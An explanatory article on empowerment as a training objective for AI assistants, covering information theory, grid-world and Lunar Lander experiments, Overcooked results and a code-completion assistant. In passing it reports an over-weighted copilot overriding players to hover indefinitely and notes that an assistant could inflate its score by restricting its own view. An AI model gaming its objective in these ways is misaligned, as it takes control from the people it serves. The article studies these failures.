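# Human empowerment as an objective for AI assistants, and the values built into it

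## What empowerment measures and why an assistant might maximise it

Some researchers propose human empowerment as an objective for AI assistants, meaning robots and software agents that act alongside a person to help them. An assistant trained on it acts to increase the number of clearly different futures that the person's own actions can bring about. It leaves the choice among those futures to the person, without estimating what the person wants. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire devised the underlying measure in 2005 as a general drive for animals and robots, which an agent could follow when it had been given no task. Over the next fifteen years, researchers adapted the measure from the agent's own options to those of a person the agent helps.

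### Guessing what a person wants

Most work on assistance instead uses goal inference, in which the assistant estimates what a person wants from what they do, then helps them get it. The basic tool is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system is given a reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain behaviour already observed. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with relying on this alone. A robot that watched someone get coffee every morning and adopted the reward function it learned would try to get coffee for itself. Also, a person who simply does a task efficiently is often a poor teacher of it.

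Their remedy is a two-player game, which researchers now call an assistance game. The human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameters that determine it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of parameters. At every step both see the state of the world and act, and the robot updates its estimate based on what the human did. In one of their examples, the two make paperclips and staples. The human can make two items, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows, and a staple is worth 1 minus that number. Suppose the number is 0.52. A human acting alone would make two paperclips. A robot that assumed the human was simply choosing the more valuable items would learn only that the number is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8.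 A human who makes one of each loses 0.04 immediately but can lead the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. Because they share the reward, both gain when the human teaches the robot what the items are worth.

For years researchers could solve only toy assistance games, with around ten or fewer possible settings of the reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number to about 10⁴⁰⁰, so the number of possible rewards alone no longer rules out goal inference. A more basic problem is that the same behaviour can fit different goals. Someone who walks past an open lift to the stairs may like the exercise, or may believe that the lift is out of order. To infer the goal, an assistant needs a model of how people turn goals into actions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises two theoretical results on this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer generally cannot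 infer both the reward function and the behaviour model from the same behaviour, and Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that assuming a wrong behaviour model almost always yields a wrong reward function. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds that the true goal may be missing from the candidates the assistant considers.

The game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fixes the hidden parameters at the start, but people's preferences are less stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney when only one is available, in three to five sessions over as much as two weeks. When the same pair of patients came up again, participants changed their answer on average 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when there were many considerations on both sides. Some of these reversals reflect fatigue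 or inattention, which an assistant ought to ignore. Others reflect a change of mind, which it ought to follow, and the two are hard to tell apart from a record of choices. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates preferences, so a system that learns from a user's reactions has helped to shape the preferences it is learning.

Current language models also have difficulty working out what users want. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting a credit card payment at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees. The researchers hid some of a simulated user's goals in planning puzzles and asked openly available models to name all the hidden goals. None of the models asked a question before answering. The strongest,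 Qwen3.5-27B, found 75% of the hidden goal conditions in its best domain, but in its weakest it named exactly the hidden set in only 15% of cases. These are small models, and the leading ones may well do better. But stronger models also struggled in *AM-Bench*, where Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 practical computer tasks. When the goal was ambiguous or missing, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. Part of that drop came from agents that rightly stopped to ask for information, because the set-up gave them no reply.

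An assistant that infers goals could avoid some mistakes by asking more questions. Sikes and Sreedharan found that questions helped a great deal in some of their domains, and an assistance game gives the robot a reason to ask them. So none of this evidence rules out goal inference. The case for empowerment is narrower, namely that an assistant with no estimate of the goal cannot act on a mistaken one.

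### Counting futures in bits

A *state* is the situation at one moment as some model records it, an *action* is whatever a person or machine can do in that state, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally likely options takes two such questions, or two bits. In general, a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits.

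*Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Take a person who presses a button and ends up in a room, and an observer who sees only the room and tries to work out which button the person pressed. The mutual information between button and room is the amount by which the sight of the room reduces the observer's uncertainty, on average. It comes out the same in the other direction, as the amount by which knowing the button reduces uncertainty about the room:

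I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later state, and H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The mutual information depends on the person's habits. If the person always presses the same button, it is zero, however many buttons there are.

Information theory has a standard way round this. Claude Shannon, who founded the field in 1948, treated communication as a sender, a receiver and a possibly noisy line between them, and defined the line's *channel capacity* as the largest mutual information that any way of using the signals could achieve. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, applied the idea to acting in the world. The agent's actions are the signal, the world is the line, and what the agent's sensors register some steps later is the message that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

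E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

In this formula, A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the sensor reading n steps later, and the maximum is over every probability distribution p(a) the agent could use to choose its sequence.

Suppose a person is in a hall with four buttons, each of which opens the way to a different room. Pressing all four equally often gives the most information. H(S′) is then 2 bits, and the button determines the room, so empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the buttons lead to the kitchen and the other two lead to the garden, the person still has four actions but only two possible outcomes, and empowerment falls to 1 bit. As Klyubin and his co-authors put it, actions with the same effect on the sensor count as a single logical action.

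Noise reduces empowerment. Suppose each button in the four-room example works seven times in ten and otherwise sends the person to one of the other three rooms at random. There are still 2 bits of uncertainty in advance about which room the person will reach, but knowing the button now leaves 1.36 bits, so empowerment is 0.64 bits. That is less than the 1 bit from the panel that reliably reaches two rooms. Many people would still choose the unreliable four-room panel because it includes the room they care about. If every button led to a random room, empowerment would be zero.

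The maximum matters when some actions control the outcome less well than others. Suppose that one button leads to the kitchen, another to the garden, and a third tosses a coin between them. A person who pressed all three equally often would generate about 0.67 bits. The hall's empowerment is 1 bit, which is reached by pressing the first two equally often and never pressing the third. The maximising distribution is used only to score a state, not to predict what the person will do or advise them. Salge and Polani illustrate this with an agent that maximises its own empowerment. It may move to a cliff edge where it could jump, but it will not jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom. Recent work on trained assistants often drops the maximum and computes the same information under the person's real behaviour, which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) calls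 effective empowerment.

When each action has a certain result, the formula reduces to counting the distinct outcomes an agent can reach. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), a companion paper by the same three authors, describes an agent on an endless grid that can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring cells. It can be in 5 different cells after one step (2.32 bits), 13 after two (3.70 bits) and 61 after five (5.93 bits). Adding a box that will not move blocks some paths and lowers five-step empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of final positions for the box and the agent is a separate outcome. If the agent's sensor does not register the box, though, pushing it adds nothing and the figure returns to 5.93 everywhere. The count therefore depends on what the sensor picks up. Klyubin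 and colleagues make the same point with a book. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are one outcome if only the page counts, and two if the feel of the hands counts as well.

The original measure scores only the last sensor reading and fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a version in which each action may respond to what has happened so far and the entire path counts. In a world without chance, their version equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. For most purposes, it is enough to think of empowerment as roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures a person can choose between.

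### From the agent's options to the person's

Klyubin and colleagues wanted one utility function, a score for how good a situation is, that would fit every organism, and did not have assistants in mind. They noticed that satisfying quite different drives leaves a creature able to do more things. More sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, higher rank gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and more money gives a person more opportunities. They summarise the resulting behaviour as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Empowerment also covers survival without a separate term, because a dead animal's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that control counts only if the agent can also sense the difference it makes.

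Work on robots extended empowerment to other people's options. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must not harm humans or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. They argued that the laws are hard to apply because they are written in words. Lawyers dispute what counts as harm, and a robot with senses quite different from ours has even less basis for deciding. They proposed replacing the laws with three quantities, all built from the same formula.

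Human empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what that person's own sensors register, and corresponds loosely to Asimov's First Law. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser bars a person's way but does not damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the laser, so a robot maximising it moves into the beam, though only when the person is close enough to walk through. The person's empowerment drops when the robot stands right beside them, where it would be in the way. No one had to tell the robot about lasers or obstruction, but it needed a model of what the person can do and perceive, which Salge and Polani call a far from trivial requirement.

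Transfer empowerment, the information that can flow from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, stands in for obedience. It is high when the robot stays where the person can affect it and responds consistently, so that the person could learn to direct it with movements. Robot empowerment, the original measure, stands in for self-preservation. These two measures can conflict. In a simulation where the robot switches off when a person comes too near, the robot loses its own influence in the same places where the person gains influence over it, because two parties cannot both have full control of one thing.

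Combining the three quantities requires choosing how much weight to give each. A strict order of priority with human empowerment first would not work, because some tiny gain in human empowerment is nearly always available, so the other two quantities would never count. Salge and Polani imagine a robot that must either scratch one human or let all the world's peaceful robots perish. A literal reading of Asimov's laws would require it to avoid the scratch. They suggest that the weights might follow from human empowerment alone if the robot looked far enough ahead, because people without robots would have fewer options later. They conjecture, without proof, that self-preservation and responsiveness are short-term stand-ins for human empowerment, because people build robots to widen their own options. They do not present the three quantities as a complete ethics for robots, and they concede that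 the calculation suits immediate dangers better than cases where a restriction now brings benefits years later.

Du and colleagues applied the idea to human users. Their assistant maximises an ordinary reward for general matters such as avoiding collisions, plus a weighted term for the person's empowerment. They illustrate how this differs from goal inference with a robot that operates four doors and a person heading for door C. A robot that infers the goal may wrongly guess B and open only that door. A robot that maximises empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. The person can then go through C without the robot having to know the goal.

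Du and colleagues call their method goal-agnostic, meaning that it uses no belief about which goal a particular person holds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares a good assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make choices instead of prescribing the best outcome. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same reasoning to assistants that write text and code. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, adopt the working hypothesis that a "completely goal-agnostic approach" is enough to make AI systems both safe and useful. However, they replace channel capacity with their own measure, individual power, which captures how well a person could attain many possible goals. The original measure is goal-agnostic in the narrow sense because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, no goal variable appears in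 its formula.

But a formula without a goal in it can still suit some people's goals better than others'. Suppose two people are in the hall with four dependable buttons, and one likes variety while the other only ever wants the kitchen. Both have 2 bits. Closing either the garden or the kitchen lowers both scores to 1.58 bits, although the second person loses nothing in the first case and the only room they want in the second. An assistant that maximises this number will work to add rooms for both people, even though only the first has a use for them.

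Klyubin and colleagues list what tends to raise empowerment. In the companion paper, they write that someone who does not know what to do should choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". This is reasonable advice for a creature without a purpose, but an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment would apply it to somebody who may already have one, and people differ in how much they want those things. Some keep their savings and their freedom of movement as long as they can. Others spend the money, settle in one town and take on a family, and may have fewer possible futures by the formula's count. The question is whether an objective that specifies no goal still ranks some of these lives above others and, if so, which parts of the formula are responsible.

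## Assistants trained in grid worlds and games

Channel capacity is hard to compute exactly, because the calculation has to cover every sequence of actions a person could take and every state each sequence could lead to. Someone with five possible moves has 3,125 sequences of five moves and almost 10 million sequences of ten. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, the standard procedure for finding a channel's capacity, uses all the resulting probabilities, and Du and colleagues point out that it does not scale to large worlds or long horizons. An assistant that learns while someone is using it has to score each state it passes through quickly, so the researchers who trained such assistants from 2020 onwards replaced empowerment with quantities that are faster to compute. These often agree with empowerment in simple worlds, but they do not measure the same thing.

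### The spread of places a person could end up

Du and colleagues first tried their method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), in a small grid, where they could estimate empowerment directly. A simulated person walks towards a goal cell, but heavy blocks stand in the way. The assistant can move any block into a free neighbouring cell. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it assumes only that the person can step into any free adjacent cell. To estimate empowerment in a given situation, the program plays out 1,000 random sequences of moves, counts the different final arrangements of person and blocks, and takes the logarithm of that count.

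Du and colleagues used a goal-inference assistant for comparison and varied its list of candidate goals. In some runs the list contained two cells, one of them the true goal. In others it left out the true goal or included every cell in the grid. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table shows how often the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

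| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| AvE's cheaper substitute for empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
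| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference worked better than empowerment when its list of possible goals was short and correct. In the centre of the grid, it got the person to the goal in about half the steps the empowerment assistant needed. With a long or wrong list, it sometimes pushed a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, and the two stayed there until time ran out. The empowerment assistant avoided this because a block beside the person reduces the number of places they can go. The step counts make goal inference look slightly better than it was, because they leave out the trials it failed.

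It is less clear how much this counts against goal inference in general. If a block covered a real person's goal, they would point at the block or complain. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment at the deadlock would have moved the block away, and they suggest combining the two methods. The grid also favors empowerment, because a person who wants to reach a cell is always better off with fewer blocks around them.

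Counting final arrangements works on a grid, but in a continuous world almost every random future ends somewhere slightly different, so the count is uninformative. AvE uses a substitute that takes less computation. It runs a handful of random futures from the current state and calculates the variance of their final positions, meaning the average squared distance from their mean position. Du and colleagues compared this variance with the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum and found the same general shape, highest when the pendulum is upright and low when it has little energy.

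The substitute differs from empowerment in two ways. First, variance depends on distance. Two destinations 10 metres apart have a variance of 25, while four destinations in a row, 1 metre apart, have a variance of 1.25. Empowerment would be 1 bit for the pair and 2 bits for the row. Second, variance does not separate control from chance. Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, but variance does not, so a person who slides in a random direction on a patch of ice would get a high score. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, stating that the substitute holds when noise is small and about equal in every state.

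### Twenty people and a lunar lander

The second test of AvE used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a site between two flags. Beginners often crash because the craft is fast and the controls are crude. Du and colleagues trained a copilot that has the same six controls as the player and can override the player's input. The copilot receives the craft's position, speed and tilt, whether it is touching the ground, and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags.

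One version of the copilot received a reward only for landing successfully at the site. The other also received a bonus equal to 0.001 times the variance of final positions over 10 random futures. Both versions could therefore learn to use the player's inputs as clues to the site's location, which amounts to goal inference without an explicit list of goals. The experiment measures what the bonus adds to this inference, whereas the grid experiment compared empowerment with goal inference.

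Du and colleagues started with simulated pilots, each a damaged copy of a well-trained one that landed 58.2% of the time on its own. Adding the bonus to the copilot raised the success rate of a pilot that did nothing from 5.9 to 9.7%, and that of a pilot that could only steer sideways from 2.8 to 10.8%. The bonus helped most with a pilot that pressed a wrong control 30% of the time, raising its success rate from 8.5 to 30.7%. This pilot landed 11.6% of the time alone, so the copilot without the bonus had made it worse. A pilot that tended to repeat its last input did about equally well with either copilot, landing 38.4% of the time without the bonus and 37.3% with it.

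Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. Each practised for 25 rounds and then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. The order varied between players so that practice wouldn't favour whichever copilot came second. The copilots had already trained for 500 rounds with a simulated pilot, and they kept learning as the person played. Players landed 17% of the time with the plain copilot and 33% with the one with the bonus. The standard deviations were 9 and 7 points, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

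The method is supposed to increase control, so the survey afterwards is more interesting than the landing rate. On a scale from 1 to 7, players agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier when it had the bonus (6.4 against 5.55). They also rated their own control over the craft higher (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was no longer significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. In their comments, players said the craft was steadier and slower, but they had less control over the left and right thrusters. Most could use the extra steadiness to reach the landing site, and when asked whether they preferred the copilot with the bonus, players most often answered 7.

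The study shows that the bonus helped people do a task the game had set them. It is weaker evidence that the players felt more in control, and a study with 20 players could easily miss a real but moderate difference.

Du and colleagues tried weights on the bonus from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and found that 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering craft can still go in many directions, whereas landing ends the game and leaves no further options. The objective alone therefore favoured staying up, although the player wanted to land. The reward for landing kept this tendency in check, and it came from designers who knew what players of this game want.

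### Counting the states another agent can reach

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper without any task reward. The helper learns to give another agent more choice. They define choice in three ways, each easier to compute than the one before.

*Discrete choice* is the number of different states the other agent could be in after n steps. It most directly matches the intuition of keeping options open, but it is impractical to count in a large world, and it treats a state the agent will almost certainly reach the same as one it has a tiny chance of reaching.

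*Entropic choice* is the entropy of the other agent's state after n steps, so it depends on how likely each state is. Suppose an agent can reach four rooms. If all four are equally likely, discrete choice is 4 and entropic choice is 2 bits. If the agent ends up in one of them 97% of the time and in each of the others 1% of the time, discrete choice is still 4, but entropic choice falls to 0.24 bits. A program can estimate entropic choice by sampling possible futures.

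*Immediate choice* is measured only one step ahead. If each action leads to a different next state, the uncertainty about the next state equals the uncertainty about the next action, so the helper only has to estimate how unpredictable the other agent's next move is and needs no model of the world. Oddly, someone who walks straight towards a door has nearly zero immediate choice, because their next step is easy to predict, while someone who hesitates at a crossroads scores high.

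None of the three measures subtracts the randomness that the agent doesn't control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes the approach as a simpler computation that depends only on the other agent's states, not its actions. In the hall where each of the four buttons leads to a random room, empowerment is zero, but discrete choice is 4 and entropic choice is the full 2 bits. This problem disappears in a world without chance, where the logarithm of discrete choice equals empowerment if the agent can steer itself to each state counted.

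Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the helper in several small worlds where the other agent, also a program, could not do well alone. In one grid, the other agent needs the helper to open a door. In a foraging game, the two collect food, some of which takes both of them to pick up. In a game of tag, the helper protects the other agent from pursuers. The helpers did about as well as agents explicitly trained to cooperate, and in some cases better.

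The result is encouraging for an agent that had no information about the other's aims. But getting through a door, gathering food and escaping capture are all easier with freedom of movement. The tests do not include an agent that wants to stay in one place or go somewhere it cannot leave. Even when the other agent's aims did benefit from freedom of movement, a helper that looked only a few steps ahead learned to block its path in a grid with a dead end. The number of steps the designer tells the helper to look ahead can thus change whether it assists or obstructs, which also matters for how the objective treats people who spend what they have.

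### Influence under the person's own habits

AvE and the choice measures need some way of imagining futures, typically a simulator that can play out random moves. That becomes a problem when the world is complicated, and random moves are also a poor model of a person, who mostly does a few sensible things. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the 2024 paper that introduced the term effective empowerment for assistants, uses the person's real behaviour instead. Its objective is:

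E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here π_H is the person's policy and π_R the assistant's. The person takes action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and s⁺ is a later state. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the person's current action reduces uncertainty about that later state. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the horizon in two ways. First, it determines how far ahead s⁺ lies, because after each step there is a chance of 1 − γ that the program stops and takes the current state as s⁺. With γ at 0.9, that is on average about ten steps. Second, it gives later terms in the sum less weight, so at the same γ, influence that the person will have in a hundred steps adds almost nothing.

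The sum makes the assistant plan ahead. The assistant can accept a small loss in the person's influence now to reach states where the person has more influence later. When the researchers instead had it take whichever action scored best immediately, it did far worse.

The paper gives a geometric picture of what the assistant is doing. In a world with three states, each state is a corner of a triangle. A point in the triangle stands for a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of the first state and 30% of the second, and the closer the point is to a corner, the more certain that state is. Each action the person can take has a point, which gives the probabilities of where they will be later if they take it. Mixing the actions in different proportions fills in the shape between the points, called a polytope. If all the actions lead to much the same future, the points sit close together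 and the shape is small. An assistant that moves an obstacle out of the way pushes the points apart, and the objective rewards it for making the shape larger.

For example, a person can head for the kitchen or the garden, but because of a stiff door they reach the place they chose only 70% of the time and otherwise end up in the other. If they choose each place half the time, the mutual information between their choice and where they end up is 0.12 bits. After the assistant fixes the door, they succeed 95% of the time, and the mutual information rises to 0.71 bits if they still choose each place equally often.

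But the result depends on how often the person takes each action. The paper describes mutual information as the distance from the average point to the furthest one, which is exact only if the person chooses actions in the proportions that maximise mutual information. Otherwise it is the average distance, weighted by how often the person takes each action. A person who heads for the kitchen nine times in ten has the same two dependable routes but an effective empowerment of only 0.30 bits, and someone who always heads for the kitchen has an effective empowerment of zero. An assistant with this objective would gain nothing by fixing the door for that last person, even though the door kept them out of the kitchen three times in ten.

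To estimate the quantity, the assistant trains neural networks on records of what happened. One network turns the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action into a list of numbers. A second does the same without the person's action, and a third does it for a future state. The training is *contrastive*, which means that the networks get a batch of present situations and a batch of futures and must learn which future followed which present. To do this well, they have to learn how much more likely a given future is after a given situation than it is in general. The product of the first and third lists, minus the product of the second and third, then gives (up to a constant) the logarithm of this ratio:

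P(s⁺ | s, the person's action) ÷ P(s⁺ | s)

If the person's action made the future that followed twice as likely, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 1 bit. If the action made no difference, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. The assistant receives the logarithm as its reward and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. As its behaviour changes, so do the records, so the program alternates between retraining the networks and retraining the assistant. This method, called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), requires observing the person's actions but doesn't need a simulator or a model of the person's goals.

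The researchers first reused the block-moving grid of Du and colleagues, with 2 blocks and then with 5, 7 and 10. With 2 blocks, ESR and AvE performed about equally well, but ESR took longer to learn. On the harder grids, ESR earned much more reward, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers also tested goal inference and a method that infers a reward from behaviour, and both failed on all but the easiest grid.

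The next environment was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes in a cramped kitchen. A program trained to imitate recorded play stood in for the human cook. The scores are average rewards in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
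| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in every kitchen, 21 to 40% above a partner that moved at random. Its lead over goal inference calls for some caution because the reward-inferring partner was weak. That partner scored far below the random one in the cramped room and about the same in the other two kitchens. The comparison also predates *AssistanceZero*, which made large assistance games workable in 2025. The collapse of AvE is the firmer finding. AvE relies on random futures, which are uninformative in a game where random moves almost never produce a meal.

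In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the ESR assistant waited for the human cook to drop an onion into an empty pot and then added another to the same pot. A second pot was almost full, and a partner trying to serve dishes as fast as possible would probably have finished filling it. The assistant followed the cook's lead because its objective rewards making the cook's actions matter more. Whether this was good help depends on whether the cook had a reason for choosing the empty pot.

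The paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and the reward a person can expect, assuming that every goal is equally likely. Its experiments used only simulated people, and the paper cautions that real people may behave differently. It notes that the formula assumes both parties see the same state, so an assistant that could limit its own view of the world might raise its score without giving the person any more control.

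### What came after

Work from 2025 and 2026, including the coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, builds more on effective empowerment than on the earlier substitutes. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds a second person to the grid and examines how helping the first affects the second. Heitzig and Potham use a measure of individual power instead of counting states.

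In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) revisit the difference between the original measure and the effective one, which they say recent work sometimes conflates. They give the example of a hiker on a mountain. The original measure, which they call potential empowerment, is highest at the peak, because trails lead down from it in every direction. An agent that seeks it climbs to the peak and stays there. Effective empowerment is high for a hiker who sets off down different trails on different occasions. They describe potential empowerment as "being in control" and effective empowerment as "actively exerting control".

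Ji and colleagues also prove what earlier researchers had only conjectured, that states with high potential empowerment lie in the middle of the largest region of reachable futures. In their grid world the middle cell scores highest, as it does in the grid of Du and colleagues. These central states are a good place to wait for an unknown task, but Ji and colleagues also show that the advantage can vanish when some goals are likelier than others or when the world is continuous. In a continuous world, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still leave an agent almost no better able to earn a reward.

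They know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in complex, continuous worlds. This partly explains why trained assistants use effective empowerment, which needs only records of behaviour.

Effective and potential empowerment are easy to confuse, even for people who work with them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* illustrates effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. It gives the agent with the key the higher score, even if that agent chooses not to leave. That is true of potential empowerment, but under the 2024 formula for effective empowerment, a key that its owner never uses adds nothing, because the formula only counts differences that the owner's behaviour makes.

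### Three scores for the same corridor

The differences matter when an assistant has to decide whom or what to help. Suppose a woman works in a study at one end of a corridor. An assistant can unlock the gym 20 metres away, or three storerooms 1, 2 and 3 metres away, or the kitchen 4 metres away. She would go to the kitchen as often as the study, and she would never enter the gym or the storerooms. She can always reach any unlocked room, and the study stays open.

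| Assistant unlocks | Variance of positions (AvE) | Rooms she can reach (discrete choice) | Information in her actions (effective empowerment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gym | 100 | 2 | 0 bits |
| The storerooms | 1.25 | 4 | 0 bits |
| The kitchen | 4 | 2 | 1 bit |

Each column ranks a different door highest. The example is artificial, but the rankings follow from the formulas. Measuring the spread of positions ranks a distant room above a useful one. Counting rooms ranks three cupboards above a kitchen, whoever the person is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a stronger result for the original measure, in which an assistant prefers to give a person wide influence over things that matter to none of their possible goals.

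An assistant trained on effective empowerment chooses the door she would have chosen, because her habits contain information about what she wants. That makes effective empowerment the least arbitrary of the three measures, and also the least neutral about the life she happens to lead. If she had never been to the gym only because it was always locked, records of her past behaviour would give the assistant no reason to open it. The gym would count only after the assistant had unlocked it for some other reason, or by chance during training, and she had started going there.

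## A coding assistant that stops where the programmer has a choice to make

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (October 2025), Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues apply effective empowerment to code completion, where an assistant proposes the next piece of a program and the programmer accepts or rejects it before continuing to type. Language models often propose too much, including parts the programmer would have wanted to decide. Ellis and colleagues therefore train an assistant to write the routine parts and then stop. They treat code as routine if a language model can predict it well.

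### Where the suggestion ends

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. The negative base-2 logarithm of that probability measures how surprising the passage is, in bits. A passage with probability one half scores 1 bit, and one with probability one quarter scores 2 bits.

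The method, Empower, takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and scores the text that follows the cut. It keeps the longest stretch whose score stays below a threshold η:

i* = the largest i for which −log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text before the cut) < η

Here π̂ is the language model that supplies the probabilities. Ellis and colleagues then train the assistant to propose exactly those i* tokens at that point. The training needs only a collection of programs, with no user ratings or list of goals.

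Suppose a program that adds up a list of prices is cut off after `for p in`. The table shows how the writer continued, with made-up probabilities.

| Next piece | Probability, given everything before it | Score in bits | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prices:` | 98% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| `total += p` | 95% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| `if total >` | 25% | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| `100:` | 12.5% | 3.00 | 5.10 |

With a threshold of 0.32 bits, the assistant learns to finish the loop and stop. With a threshold of 4 bits, it also learns to start the `if` and leaves only the number to the programmer. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 bits in their simulation and 4 bits in their study with people. The lower threshold keeps a passage only if its probability is above about 80%, while the higher one accepts anything above 6.25%. The higher threshold can therefore accept a passage that settles three fifty-fifty choices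 in a row. This made the assistant that people tried much more likely to make decisions for them than the one in the simulation.

### From influence to predictability

The derivation starts from the effective empowerment of a programmer at one point in the text:

I(a ; ℓ⁺ | ℓ) = H(a | ℓ) − H(a | ℓ⁺, ℓ) ≤ H(a | ℓ)

Here ℓ is the text so far, a is what the programmer types next, and ℓ⁺ is the text afterwards. Ellis and colleagues' most drastic simplification is to set the discount rate γ to 0, so only the next state counts. Choosing a data structure on line 3 may shape the next 200 lines, but it scores no higher than an equally surprising variable name. Setting γ to 0 also separates Empower from the theory behind effective empowerment, because the proof in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that links empowerment to reward needs a long horizon, with γ close to 1.

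Next, they replace the information with its upper bound, the entropy of what the programmer types. How loose the bound is depends on how the state is described. If the state is the text itself and nobody deletes anything, the later text shows exactly what the programmer typed, so the last term is zero and the bound is exact. If the state is what the program does when it runs, the bound can be very loose. For example, whether the programmer names a variable `total` or `s` may be hard to predict, but it makes no difference to the result. The bound at least errs on the side of caution, since text with low entropy can't have much immediate influence. An assistant that relied on it would leave the programmer some trivial typing.

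The last step estimates the entropy from a single example. The exact entropy depends on how likely this programmer is to type each possible continuation, which nobody knows, so Ellis and colleagues use the language model's probability for the one continuation in the data. Averaged over many examples, this overestimates the entropy if the model's probabilities differ from the programmer's, which is again cautious. For a single example, though, the estimate can be far too low, and the same point in a program can count as routine or as a decision depending on what the writer chose. Suppose nine programmers in ten begin a file one way and the tenth begins it differently, and the model has these proportions right. The entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits if the writer chose the common way and 3.32 bits if the writer chose the other. With the threshold at 0.32, the assistant learns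 to write the common opening and learns nothing from the rare one.

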